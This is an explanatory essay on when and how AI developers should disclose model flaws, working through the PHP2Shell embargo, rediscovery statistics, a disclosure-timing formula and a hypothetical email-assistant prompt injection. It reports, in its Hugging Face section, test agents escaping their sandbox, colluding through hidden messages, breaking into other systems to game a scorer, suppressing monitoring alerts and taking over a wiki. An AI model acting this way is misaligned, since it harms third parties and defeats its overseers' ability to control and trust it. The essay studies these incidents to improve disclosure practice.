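Publication then led to many more attacks. The paper's abstract, which Schneier (2012) reproduces in *Studying Zero-Day Attacks*, puts the increase at up to 100,000 times. That figure is the most extreme case, and it measures the number of attacks rather than the damage they caused. The study covers only flaws that attackers eventually used, so it can't be used to estimate how often a secret flaw goes unexploited.

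Attackers now need much less time to act on a published flaw. The think tank RAND found that a skilled team took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working attack (*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*, 2017). The makers of WordPress, a program for running websites, patched a critical flaw on 17 July 2026, and Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records the first probing for it at 23:29 UTC that day.

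Hosting companies use cPanel to manage websites. One of them saw attempts to exploit a flaw in it on 23 February 2026, about 64 days before any public warning, according to Webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). rfxn's *cPanel SessionScribe field notes* describe 17 days of quiet probing in April, followed by a 72-hour surge after the maker disclosed the flaw. Keeping the flaw secret had not protected some of the victims, but disclosing it still brought many more attackers.

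### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), on 11 August the security firm Calif had reported a working attack and OpenAI had independently reported the same underlying cause.

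The fix needed a long embargo because the PHP project publishes only source code. A member of the Foundation's security team told Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that Linux distributions and others have to build this code into the packages people install. Nearly 100 vendors worked towards a common date of 22 October. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules in advance to protect sites that would be slow to update.

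The flaws stayed secret for 70 days. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, a forum user posted their two catalogue numbers and said the flaws let attackers take over servers. The user had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Five hours later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, then deleted it, but copies spread (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). The maintainers brought the repair's release forward by a day. They could not release it immediately because distributors were still packaging it and many users would have had no easy way to install it.

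Organisations had 23 hours between the leak and the repair, and some used that time to protect themselves. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the EU institutions' computer emergency team advised anyone who could not patch immediately to consider disconnecting their applications from the internet. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Organisations could take these precautions without knowing how the attack worked.

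Amazon detected an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, three days before the leak, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026). *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that decoy servers received the first request resembling an attack seven hours after the leak, and a second kind of attempt less than two and a half hours after the patches came out. By the next day, attempts had reached the millions, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026).

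Few of these attempts seem to have succeeded. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, admits to expecting a wave of mass hacking that didn't come, and attributes its absence to the embargo and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. But Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the alarm had been an overreaction.

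The mild outcome is weak evidence that early publication is safe. The forum post contained no technical details, the largest hosts had already prepared, and the attack was hard to build. A leaked jailbreak prompt would have none of these advantages.

### How long a flaw stays secret

The case for waiting depends on how often others independently find a flaw while it is still secret, which is called rediscovery. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 unpublished flaws. Outsiders had found only 0.87% of them after 90 days and 5.7% after a year, CyberScoop reported. After 14 years, they had found 40%.

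*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found much more rediscovery. Other people also found 12.7% of the flaws in the study, and 21.9% of those in Android, the phone operating system. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Android and the Chrome browser happened within a month of the original disclosure. So others found at least 13% of the Android flaws in the first month, or about 0.5% a day. RAND's 90-day figure works out to about 0.01% a day.

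The fiftyfold gap arises partly because the teams counted different kinds of flaws. People who stockpile flaws for espionage prefer obscure ones, and RAND could not see flaws that others had found and also kept secret. Android and Chrome attract many researchers, many of whom look in the same places. A fault in a popular AI model is probably more like a flaw in Android than one in an espionage stockpile.

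Both studies predate AI tools that find flaws. In the PHP case, a flaw that had been in the code for over a decade came to light twice in one day. The overlap is less surprising given that Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, and both finders had reason to examine the same code with similar tools.

A third discovery is more worrying. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a software security company, that something was coming in PHP. According to its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), the company found the flaw that night with its own tools and a frontier model, using a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities. Most attackers did not know which program to search, as Chainguard did, but they can run the same models on every important program and wait.

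The first known hostile attempt came 67 days after Calif's report, which crudely suggests that attackers had about a 1.5% chance of finding the flaw each day. One case isn't enough to establish a rate, and Whittaker notes that the attackers may have stolen the details instead of finding the flaw themselves.

Attackers may rediscover jailbreaks much faster, because any prompt that unlocks the same help will do, and a great many such prompts work on some leading models. But a fault that affects only one reseller's customers, as in the invented malware filter example, might go unnoticed for months.

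### Whether publication speeds up repairs

A software company bears only part of the losses its users suffer from a flaw, so without the threat of publication it may repair the flaw later than would be best for everyone. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), using data from CERT/CC and a commercial database. Disclosure made companies 137% more likely to release a patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies also repaired severe flaws faster.

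Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted how long the flaws in Arora and colleagues' data from 2001 to 2003 had stayed unrepaired, and questioned whether publicity speeds up patches. Such a simple plot may mislead, because if researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers repair those first, privately reported flaws will seem to get faster repairs even if publicity helps. Arora and colleagues' estimate is the better guide, though it describes a software industry that often ignored private reports.

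Publicity seems to do less to hurry the people who have to install a patch. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study of 473 exploited flaws by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute. The study found that releasing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies fix the problem more urgently. This matters little for a hosted model, because the developer's repair reaches every user.

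The PHP maintainers' delay shows how a repair can stall without pressure. One of their developers noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024. Every repair had a drawback, nobody had found a way to exploit the problem, and the team, which decided by consensus, started and stopped work for months. The Foundation called this "a structural failure". After 11 August 2026, the repair became its top priority and took 71 days. A working attack and the knowledge that others had found the same problem made the repair urgent, but the Foundation had also hired more people by then.

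This is another reason for an AI developer that finds a fault in its own model to announce the embargo's end date, since a private target date is unlikely to have the effect that Arora and colleagues measured.

### Information hazards and the least cautious holder

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. Three of his categories are useful here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop. An attention hazard comes from publicity that leads people to information they might otherwise have overlooked.

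A jailbreak prompt is a data hazard, the news that a certain style of prompt defeats a certain safeguard is an idea hazard, and a bare announcement that a model has a serious weakness creates an attention hazard. Withholding the prompt addresses only the data hazard. Chainguard's discovery shows how dangerous the other two can be now that AI does much of the searching. The company needed to know only the program's name and that there was something to find.

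Bostrom's categories do not determine when a developer should publish, and often the developer can't decide alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the difficulty in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several people hold the same information, each honestly judges whether publishing it would do more good than harm, and any of them can publish. Their judgements will differ, and the information comes out as soon as the most optimistic person decides to act. The larger the group, the more likely this person is to have misjudged.

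Chainguard's early release fits this pattern. The company shipped repaired versions of PHP at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the agreed time. Because attackers can find a flaw by studying its patch, this exposed everyone who was still waiting for the fix. Lorenc defends the release by arguing that the flaw was easy to find, that news of it had already leaked, and that other vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replies that there were "no confirmed exploits", only people probing and trying.

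Barnes agrees with Adermann because somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first probe would never last. That seems right given the evidence available that night. Amazon's report of an attempt on 17 October makes Lorenc's fear look more reasonable in hindsight, but it doesn't show that the six hours protected more people than they exposed.

If each of 100 vendors independently had a 1% chance of reaching Lorenc's conclusion, there was a 63% chance that at least one would (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that those who hold such information defer to the group's judgement. Members of an embargo should agree at the start who can end it and what evidence would justify ending it, for example a confirmed break-in but not a failed attempt. A developer should also have its public notice ready from the day it first tells anyone else, because the least cautious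 of those who know may publish early.

### Working out the better date

Suppose a company sells a hosted assistant that reads its customers' email. The company discovers that hidden text in a message can make the assistant forward private files to the sender. The repair will take 30 days. Until then, customers can protect themselves by disconnecting the assistant from their email, but only if they know about the problem.

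Suppose the company stays silent and attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding the flaw, which they start using the next day. The chance that they are already attacking is zero on day 1, about 9% on day 10 and 25% on day 30. Adding up the chances for all 30 days gives an expected 4 days of attack.

Suppose the company publishes everything immediately and attackers need 2 days to prepare. They then attack for 28 days, but can't harm customers who have disconnected the assistant. If half the customers have disconnected it, the harm equals 14 days of attacks on all customers, far more than 4. Immediate publication does less harm only if more than 86% of customers disconnect the assistant (1 − 4/28).

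In general, let T be the days until the repair, p the daily chance that attackers find the flaw, d the days they need after publication, and u the share of users who protect themselves. The expected days of attack under secrecy, S, are:

> S = T − (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) / p

Immediate publication does less harm if:

> u > 1 − S / (T − d)

The result depends heavily on p. The table keeps the repair at 30 days and the attackers' preparation at 2.

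| Daily chance that attackers find the flaw | Expected days of attack if it stays secret | Share of users who must protect themselves for immediate publication to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 98% |
| 1% | 4.0 | 86% |
| 5% | 14.3 | 49% |
| 10% | 20.4 | 27% |
| 25% | 26.0 | 7% |
| 50% | 28.0 | 0% |

At Android's rate of about 0.5% a day, waiting for the repair is clearly better. If AI has raised the rate to 10% a day, publishing immediately is better as long as at least a little over a quarter of users are expected to act.

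Telling more people has a similar effect. Suppose attackers have a 1% daily chance of finding the flaw themselves, and each of 100 trusted recipients has a 0.1% daily chance of leaking it to the attackers. The chance that attackers learn of the flaw is then about 10% a day, and the threshold falls from 86% to about 26%. An embargo of sensible length for five organisations may therefore be too long for a hundred.

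The formula assumes that the daily chance stays constant, that users who act do so within two days and are then completely safe, and that the repair works for everyone on day 30. The last assumption suits a hosted model but is wrong for PHP. Attackers ignore many flaws, but this doesn't affect the comparison because a flaw nobody would use does no harm under either plan.

Two other assumptions affect the threshold more. The first is that a day of attack by hundreds of gangs does no more harm than a day of attack by one. If publication brings five times as much attack activity as a secret discovery, the threshold rises from 86% to 97% when p is 1%, and from 27% to 85% when p is 10%. The second is that publication does not speed up the repair. If publicity cut the repair from 30 days to 20, the threshold would fall from 86% to 78% when p is 1%.

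### When the case changes

If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, attacks will continue for the full 30 days if the developer waits. But publication will draw in other attackers. If it multiplies attacks by m, publishing does less harm than waiting when u, the share of users who protect themselves, is greater than 1 − 1/m. When a jailbreak is already circulating on public forums, m is close to 1, so the developer should publish at once. When only one gang has it and publication would bring five times as many attacks, more than 80% of users would have to protect themselves for publication to do less harm. In that case, the developer should immediately warn the gang's likely victims and tell the public how to protect themselves, but keep the method private until the flaw is repaired.

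If no repair is in sight, secrecy becomes less useful over time. When attackers have a 1% chance of finding the flaw each day, publishing now does less harm than waiting 30 days only if more than 86% of users can protect themselves. The threshold falls to 65% for a 90-day wait and 26% for a year. Attackers will find the flaw after 100 days on average, however long the developer stays silent. The developer should therefore use the time to prepare users, and publish as soon as enough of them can protect themselves. If a model has revealed how to make a pathogen, hardly anyone can protect themselves, so publishing the details could never meet the threshold.

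With an open-weight model, T must be the time outside defenders need to prepare, because a repair never reaches every copy. Attackers can also test prompts on their own computers, where the developer can't see the attempts or close their accounts, which probably makes rediscovery faster. If the chance of rediscovery is 3% a day, attackers find the weakness after 33 days on average, close to the 30-day limit suggested earlier for these models. At 10% a day, the average is only 10 days. The developer should publish when the defenders are ready or when this average time has passed, whichever comes first.

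Users can often protect themselves without knowing the details. The email company could tell customers to disconnect the assistant without mentioning hidden text. Attackers would then have to find the method themselves, though they would know there was something to look for. If the warning raises their daily chance of finding it from 1% to 2%, it does less harm than silence as long as at least 45% of customers act on it, about half the share that full publication requires. If it raises the chance to 50%, as Chainguard's experience suggests it could, the required share is again 86%.

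In such a case, the company can give the warning later. If customers need only a day to disconnect the assistant, the company can warn them one day before the repair. A 50% chance that attackers discover the flaw from the warning then adds at most half a day of attacks on average. The PHP maintainers gave their official warning about a day before the repair, though only because of the leak. The company doesn't need to delay the warning for an ordinary jailbreak and can send it in the first week.

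Attackers can't use a fault such as flattery, so publishing it adds no attacks. Users suffer from it every day, so S counts every day, and any share of users above zero justifies publishing at once. By contrast, if the developer can repair a hosted model within two days, it may as well do so before publishing. Attackers would have little time to use a publication, but they are even less likely to find the fault unaided in that time.

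### Guesses, bias and the right to be told

The daily chance of discovery is largely a guess, but the developer does not need to know it exactly. If it expects half its customers to act on a warning, full publication is better when the daily chance is above about 5%. Staff can then ask whether attackers are more likely than not to find the fault within two weeks, which is roughly what 5% a day means. If they disagree, a trial could inform their estimates. For example, the developer could give several testers the public version of the model and record how long they take to find the fault.

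The other quantities are easier to check. Engineers can estimate the repair time, and the company can use a hosted model's logs to count how many customers changed their settings after an earlier warning. The calculation is most useful when every plausible value gives the same answer. For example, if the threshold is never below 80% and no more than 30% of customers responded to any earlier warning, the company should wait for the repair.

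A harder problem is the company's own stake in the estimate. Publication embarrasses the company, while its users bear most of the harm from delay, so it may exaggerate the danger of publishing. Independent experts also overestimate this danger, as Whittaker did in the PHP case by predicting mass attacks, with no reputation to protect by doing so. But a company is likely to err consistently on the side of silence.

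Suppose half the customers would protect themselves. A company that assumes a 1% daily chance when the truth is 10% will wait, and its users will suffer about 20 expected days of attack instead of 14. If it assumes 10% when the truth is 1%, it will publish, and its users will suffer 14 instead of 4. Publishing by mistake does more harm in this example than waiting by mistake, so a general rule to publish early would be the wrong remedy for a company's bias. It would be better for an outside expert, or at least a team that isn't responsible for the company's image, to write down the estimates before anyone chooses the date, so that the company could later compare them with what happened.

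Finally, the sum counts only days of attack. A customer who keeps sending confidential files through the assistant has a reasonable claim to know about the risk, even if the warning doesn't change the total harm. Customers differ in the risks they will accept, so a divorce lawyer might disconnect the assistant while a florist keeps it. Customers may also trust the company's later warnings less if they discover that it knew about the risk and stayed silent.

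The developer can put a rough number on this. If it treats each day of silence as equal to a tenth of a day of attack, 30 days of silence add the equivalent of 3 days of attack to the harm of waiting, and the threshold falls from 86% to about 75%. Someone who cares more about the right to be told would choose a larger number than a tenth. Public warnings can also do harm, as the scares over contraceptive pills and statins showed, but a right to know about the risk does not require the developer to reveal the exact hidden text. Once the hosted assistant is safe, waiting no longer prevents any attacks on it, so the developer must publish even if it gives the customers' right to know only a small weight.

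## Publishing in stages and correcting the record

A developer usually has to disclose a problem publicly before it can explain what went wrong. It can start with a short notice that lets people protect themselves, post updates as the investigation continues, and publish a full account once staff understand the cause.

### What each stage should contain

A first notice should cover what the company knows, what it does not yet know, whom the problem affects, what those people should do now, and when the next update will come. The known facts should include dates. A customer who is told that intruders were active from 11 to 13 July, not just "recently", can search three days of records instead of possibly months.

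| Stage | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| First notice, within days | The five items above and an address for questions | How the attack worked, the names of products that still have the flaw, victims' names unless they agree, and guesses about the culprit or motive |
| Updates, on dates announced in advance | New facts, answers to earlier questions, corrections, newly discovered victims, and the date of the next update | Anything that would help attackers use a flaw nobody has repaired |
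| Full account, once staff know the cause | A complete timeline with the warnings that staff missed, the cause, the damage, the remedy, and what nobody could establish | Passwords and keys, personal data, and prompts that still work |

In the invented case of the malware filter, the company posted two sentences on 16 June, a week after it had restored the filter. It could have posted this on 9 June:

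> A filter that blocks requests for malware was off from 3 March to 9 June for customers who reach our model through one reseller. One of our engineers noticed on 2 June, and the filter is working again. We do not yet know how many people obtained malware or whether anyone has used it. The reseller has written to all the customers concerned. We ask them to search their records for requests for malware between those dates. We will post again here by 16 June, even if we have learned nothing new.

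The company can promise to post an update by 16 June, even if it has learned nothing new. The EU's AI Office gets updates every four weeks. Customers deciding whether to keep using a product need them more often, so weekly updates are a reasonable default until those customers are safe.

Readers also need to know how confident the company is in each statement. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary from August 2026, uses four labels. A claim is confirmed if named evidence supports it, assessed if it is an interpretation of stated evidence, unknown if investigators have not settled it, and corrected if a later dated statement changes it. The commentary also recommends separate sentences for what intruders could read, what they could change and what they did change. For example, "No altered software reached customers" may be true even if the intruders could have altered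 the software.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Agents running on two of the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and the other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers and reduced other safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the intrusion doesn't show how the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol behaves. It is still an unusually good case for studying staged publication, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both published several accounts of it.

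| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing an internal system, and they let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity brings the system down; OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it, repairs it and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its first notice |
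| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affects OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detects unusual activity in the company's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first statement |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction, which it corrects over the next few days |
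| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI adds updates to its statement |
| 5 August | OpenAI's staff describe the incident at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The sources give different dates for OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which bases its chronology on the Black Hat talk, gives 16 July. The table uses 17 July, the date in OpenAI's technical report.

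The two companies made the link almost by accident. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

### Publishing before anyone knew the culprit

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after cutting off the intruders. The company reported that an AI agent system had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. It was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data, and it didn't know which model had driven the attack. It asked users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and to check their accounts for unusual activity.

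Hugging Face was right to warn users before it knew who was responsible, because they had to replace their tokens no matter who might have stolen them. If it had waited for OpenAI to come forward, users would have gone another five days without a reason to check their accounts. The doubt about customer data was also justified, since the company later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

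The notice had weaknesses too. Hugging Face gave no exact dates, only "earlier this week" and "over a weekend", and didn't say when it would post the next update. One commenter asked how to get notifications of future incidents. The company also guessed unnecessarily. It said it did not know which model the attacker had used, but named only two possibilities, a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. In fact, a developer had been running its own models with reduced safeguards. This guess did little damage, but naming the wrong company or country could have done a lot.

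### OpenAI's first statement

OpenAI went public quickly, one day after linking its agents to the break-in. In its 21 July statement, OpenAI (2026) accepted that its models were responsible, named GPT-5.6 Sol, disclosed that it had reduced the models' refusals, and called its findings preliminary. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation.

Others thought OpenAI had said far too little. Forlini (2026) collected their complaints three days later in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works for a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know how the main agent had justified its behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 areas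 to explore, including whether the two models had colluded. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating. A spokesperson promised a technical report but gave no date.

Some of these demands came too early. Explaining the agents' reasoning meant reading a huge number of records, which nobody could have done well in a day. But OpenAI left out other things it could easily have supplied on 21 July, as poor first notices typically do.

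OpenAI did not give the date of the break-in or the date it first noticed anything, though it knew at least when its own alert had come. Without these dates, readers could not tell that the break-in had ended six days before the alert. They could easily have thought that OpenAI detected it while it was happening, because OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the technical report, the alert was about activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff did not connect it to Hugging Face until the next day.

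OpenAI also had to revise some of its claims. It called the unnamed model "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be using it. A week later it said the model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release. OpenAI had also said in the statement that "all evidence" pointed to agents looking for the test's solutions, but outside investigators later concluded that the agents had mainly been pursuing a different goal. A company that has looked at only part of its evidence should call such a claim its current assessment.

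Finally, OpenAI said it would share more details only when its investigation was complete. It posted an update on 28 July, a week after the statement, so it could easily have promised one for that day. People would then have known that an update was coming, and when.

The statement also offered little to possible victims. OpenAI invited defenders to apply for access to its cyber models, but it didn't tell people how to check whether its agents had used their accounts. On 28 July, it disclosed that the agents had used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on four other services, and it said it would notify those services directly.

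### The warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that there had been warnings for weeks. Since May, agents had been leaving one another messages in an internal program for storing software. Around 26 May, one of the company's teams saw them doing this and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

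The agents then overloaded the program, and it failed late on 4 July. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. On 6 July OpenAI told the program's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages and were back on the internet.

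OpenAI quickly dealt with the breach as a flaw in another company's software. It seems to have had no comparable routine for dealing with its agents' cooperation to escape, which was the other half of the problem. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages were. If the day-zero rule proposed earlier covered internal models, day zero would have been 5 July at the latest.

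Keeping the tests stopped until staff understood the agents' behaviour would probably have protected Hugging Face. A public notice that week would probably not have been enough, since nobody knew where the agents would go next. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A company that has just discovered an incident may not know which earlier events were related to it. But OpenAI knew on 21 July that agents in the same test had taken over one of its systems that month, and it could have written that it was checking for a connection. The public first heard of the earlier breach at Black Hat on 5 August.

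### Corrections

Hugging Face's reconstruction of 27 July gave the times of events to the minute and described the damage in detail. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the reconstruction settled two of the main open questions, how the attack had unfolded and what had happened to customers' data. But it was still the victim's own account, so it did not provide outside confirmation.

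The company soon had to correct its account. It had not clearly separated the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days that the agents spent in Hugging Face's own systems. It had said the five customer datasets contained answers to hacking tests, but later wrote only that their names and files suggested a connection. It also had to clarify that the agents used a program a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, but did not compromise Modal's own platform, and that the maintainers of ExploitGym had played no part in OpenAI's test.

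Such mistakes are normal when a company publishes an account of some 17,600 actions two weeks after the event. How the company corrects them matters more. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face "quietly" updated its post to clear Modal. A reader who had seen the earlier version would not have known to look again and might have stopped using Modal for no reason. The old wording also survives in noze's summary, which still describes the five datasets as holding solutions.

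OpenAI put dated updates at the top of its statement and left the original text below, so anyone can compare the two. But the original text still contains the unmarked phrase "pre-release model", which will mislead readers who skip the updates. A good correction gives the date, the old claim, the new claim and the reason for the change, with a mark beside the original sentence. If the mistake hurt a company, the author should also send the correction to it and to journalists who repeated the claim.

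A narrowly worded update can leave a wrong impression even if it is accurate. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. In the August report it added that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. This internal model was from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. It was not due for release either, and it had not attacked Hugging Face. But customers waiting for Astra would have wanted to know about the incident, and OpenAI could have mentioned it in the July update if its staff had already confirmed it.

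OpenAI's delay in naming a flawed JFrog product is a good example of withholding details. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, but it didn't name the product because the maker was still working on a patch. It named the product a week later, after JFrog had released the patch. Readers lost little by waiting, and attackers didn't learn from OpenAI which product to examine while it was still unpatched.

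### The full accounts of 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first statement. The report's greatest strength is that it includes embarrassing facts, such as the decision on 27 June to let the test run. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents and provided less technical evidence than Hugging Face had. OpenAI also left out the agents' messages, although its staff had shown some at Black Hat.

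Any good reasons to withhold technical evidence hardly apply to messages that OpenAI had already made public. The instructions matter because they would show whether the researchers had told the agents to stay within the test. ExploitGym comes with standard instructions that a company can change, so OpenAI could at least have disclosed whether it had changed them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices with access to more than a thousand transcripts. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their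 cheating look legitimate. This changes the lesson for other developers, because locking away a test's answers would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

Wijk and colleagues also published their terms. They took no payment from OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information, but they could state at the top of the report whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where noted. This arrangement lets a company keep raw transcripts private while outsiders check its claims about them. Its main limit is its scope, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation and plans for improvement. Wijk and colleagues also had not seen OpenAI's technical report before publication. The public must therefore rely on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew and when.

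Readers also can't tell from a full account of one incident how many others there were. On 5 September, ten days after the reports, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed its agents' takeover of a German website (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Outside researchers had published their findings about the takeover the day before. OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, which cites Reuters. The company said it was "past time" to define when and how it shares such incidents.

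### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He claims it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

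Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports allegations that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, though it told investigators there had been more than 80.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, described "an extensive and transparent effort" since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company lists its technical report, the independent report and its new framework for disclosure. It also says in a statement that it has notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

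No court has ruled on the allegations, and both sides may be partly right. OpenAI published more about the Hugging Face break-in than companies usually publish about their failures. It was still searching its records in the autumn, so it could not have described every incident fully. But the state's complaint is about incidents the company already knew of, which OpenAI's list of publications doesn't cover. Some of the 53 may have been trivial or affected no one outside the company, but outsiders cannot tell because OpenAI has not explained how it chose the 27.

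The suit may make other companies more reluctant to publish, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. But the allegation that OpenAI withheld information is based on what it left out, and publishing less would have strengthened that allegation.

A developer with dozens of unfinished investigations can keep a public list of them, like the list of embargoes proposed earlier. Each entry would say when the incident happened, when staff discovered it, whether it affected anyone outside the company, whether the company had told them, and when the company expected to publish more. If an incident is still too sensitive to describe, its entry could contain only a number and the date of the next update. With such a list, OpenAI's public total would have matched the one it gave investigators, and people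 could have seen how many of the incidents had affected outsiders.

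## How long AI companies have taken

The table below gives the public dates for thirteen disclosures from 2025 and 2026. Several concern unreleased models, or released models that testers ran with reduced safeguards, so not all are post-release findings, but they do show how long companies took. "Detection" is the day the company says it recognised the problem. Meta and Google have not given that day for their test intrusions, so the table uses the time their testing contractor told them.

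| Case | Event | Detection | First private notification | First public notice | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 25 April 2025 | 27 April | None known | 27 April | Users' complaints |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | None known | 8 July | Users' complaints |
| Claude's quality bugs | 5 August 2025 | Late August | Unknown | Late August, for one bug | Users' complaints |
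| Espionage using Claude | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | 13 November | The company |
| Meta's account recovery bug | 17 April 2026 | 31 May | 12 June | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | 9 June 2026 (release) | 11 June, by Amazon | 11 June | 12 June | An authority |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July 2026 | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | The victim, then the company |
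| Anthropic's three organisations | April 2026 (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | The company |
| Meta's test intrusion | Unknown | Late July 2026 | Unknown | 5 or 6 August | Apparently the press |
| Google's test intrusions | May 2026 | Late July | Unknown | 18 September | The press |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the US) | 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | An authority |
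| US government websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25 September 2026 | The company, outside researchers and the press |
| UK institute's test of Mythos 5 | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably by 4 August | Unknown |

The next table shows the number of days between these dates. It gives a range where a source specifies only a month or part of one. For Hugging Face, the count ends with OpenAI's statement, not the victim's. For Medicare, the count starts from the Australian date; using the American date would add a day.

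| Case | Event to detection | Detection to private notification | Detection to public notice | Event to public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
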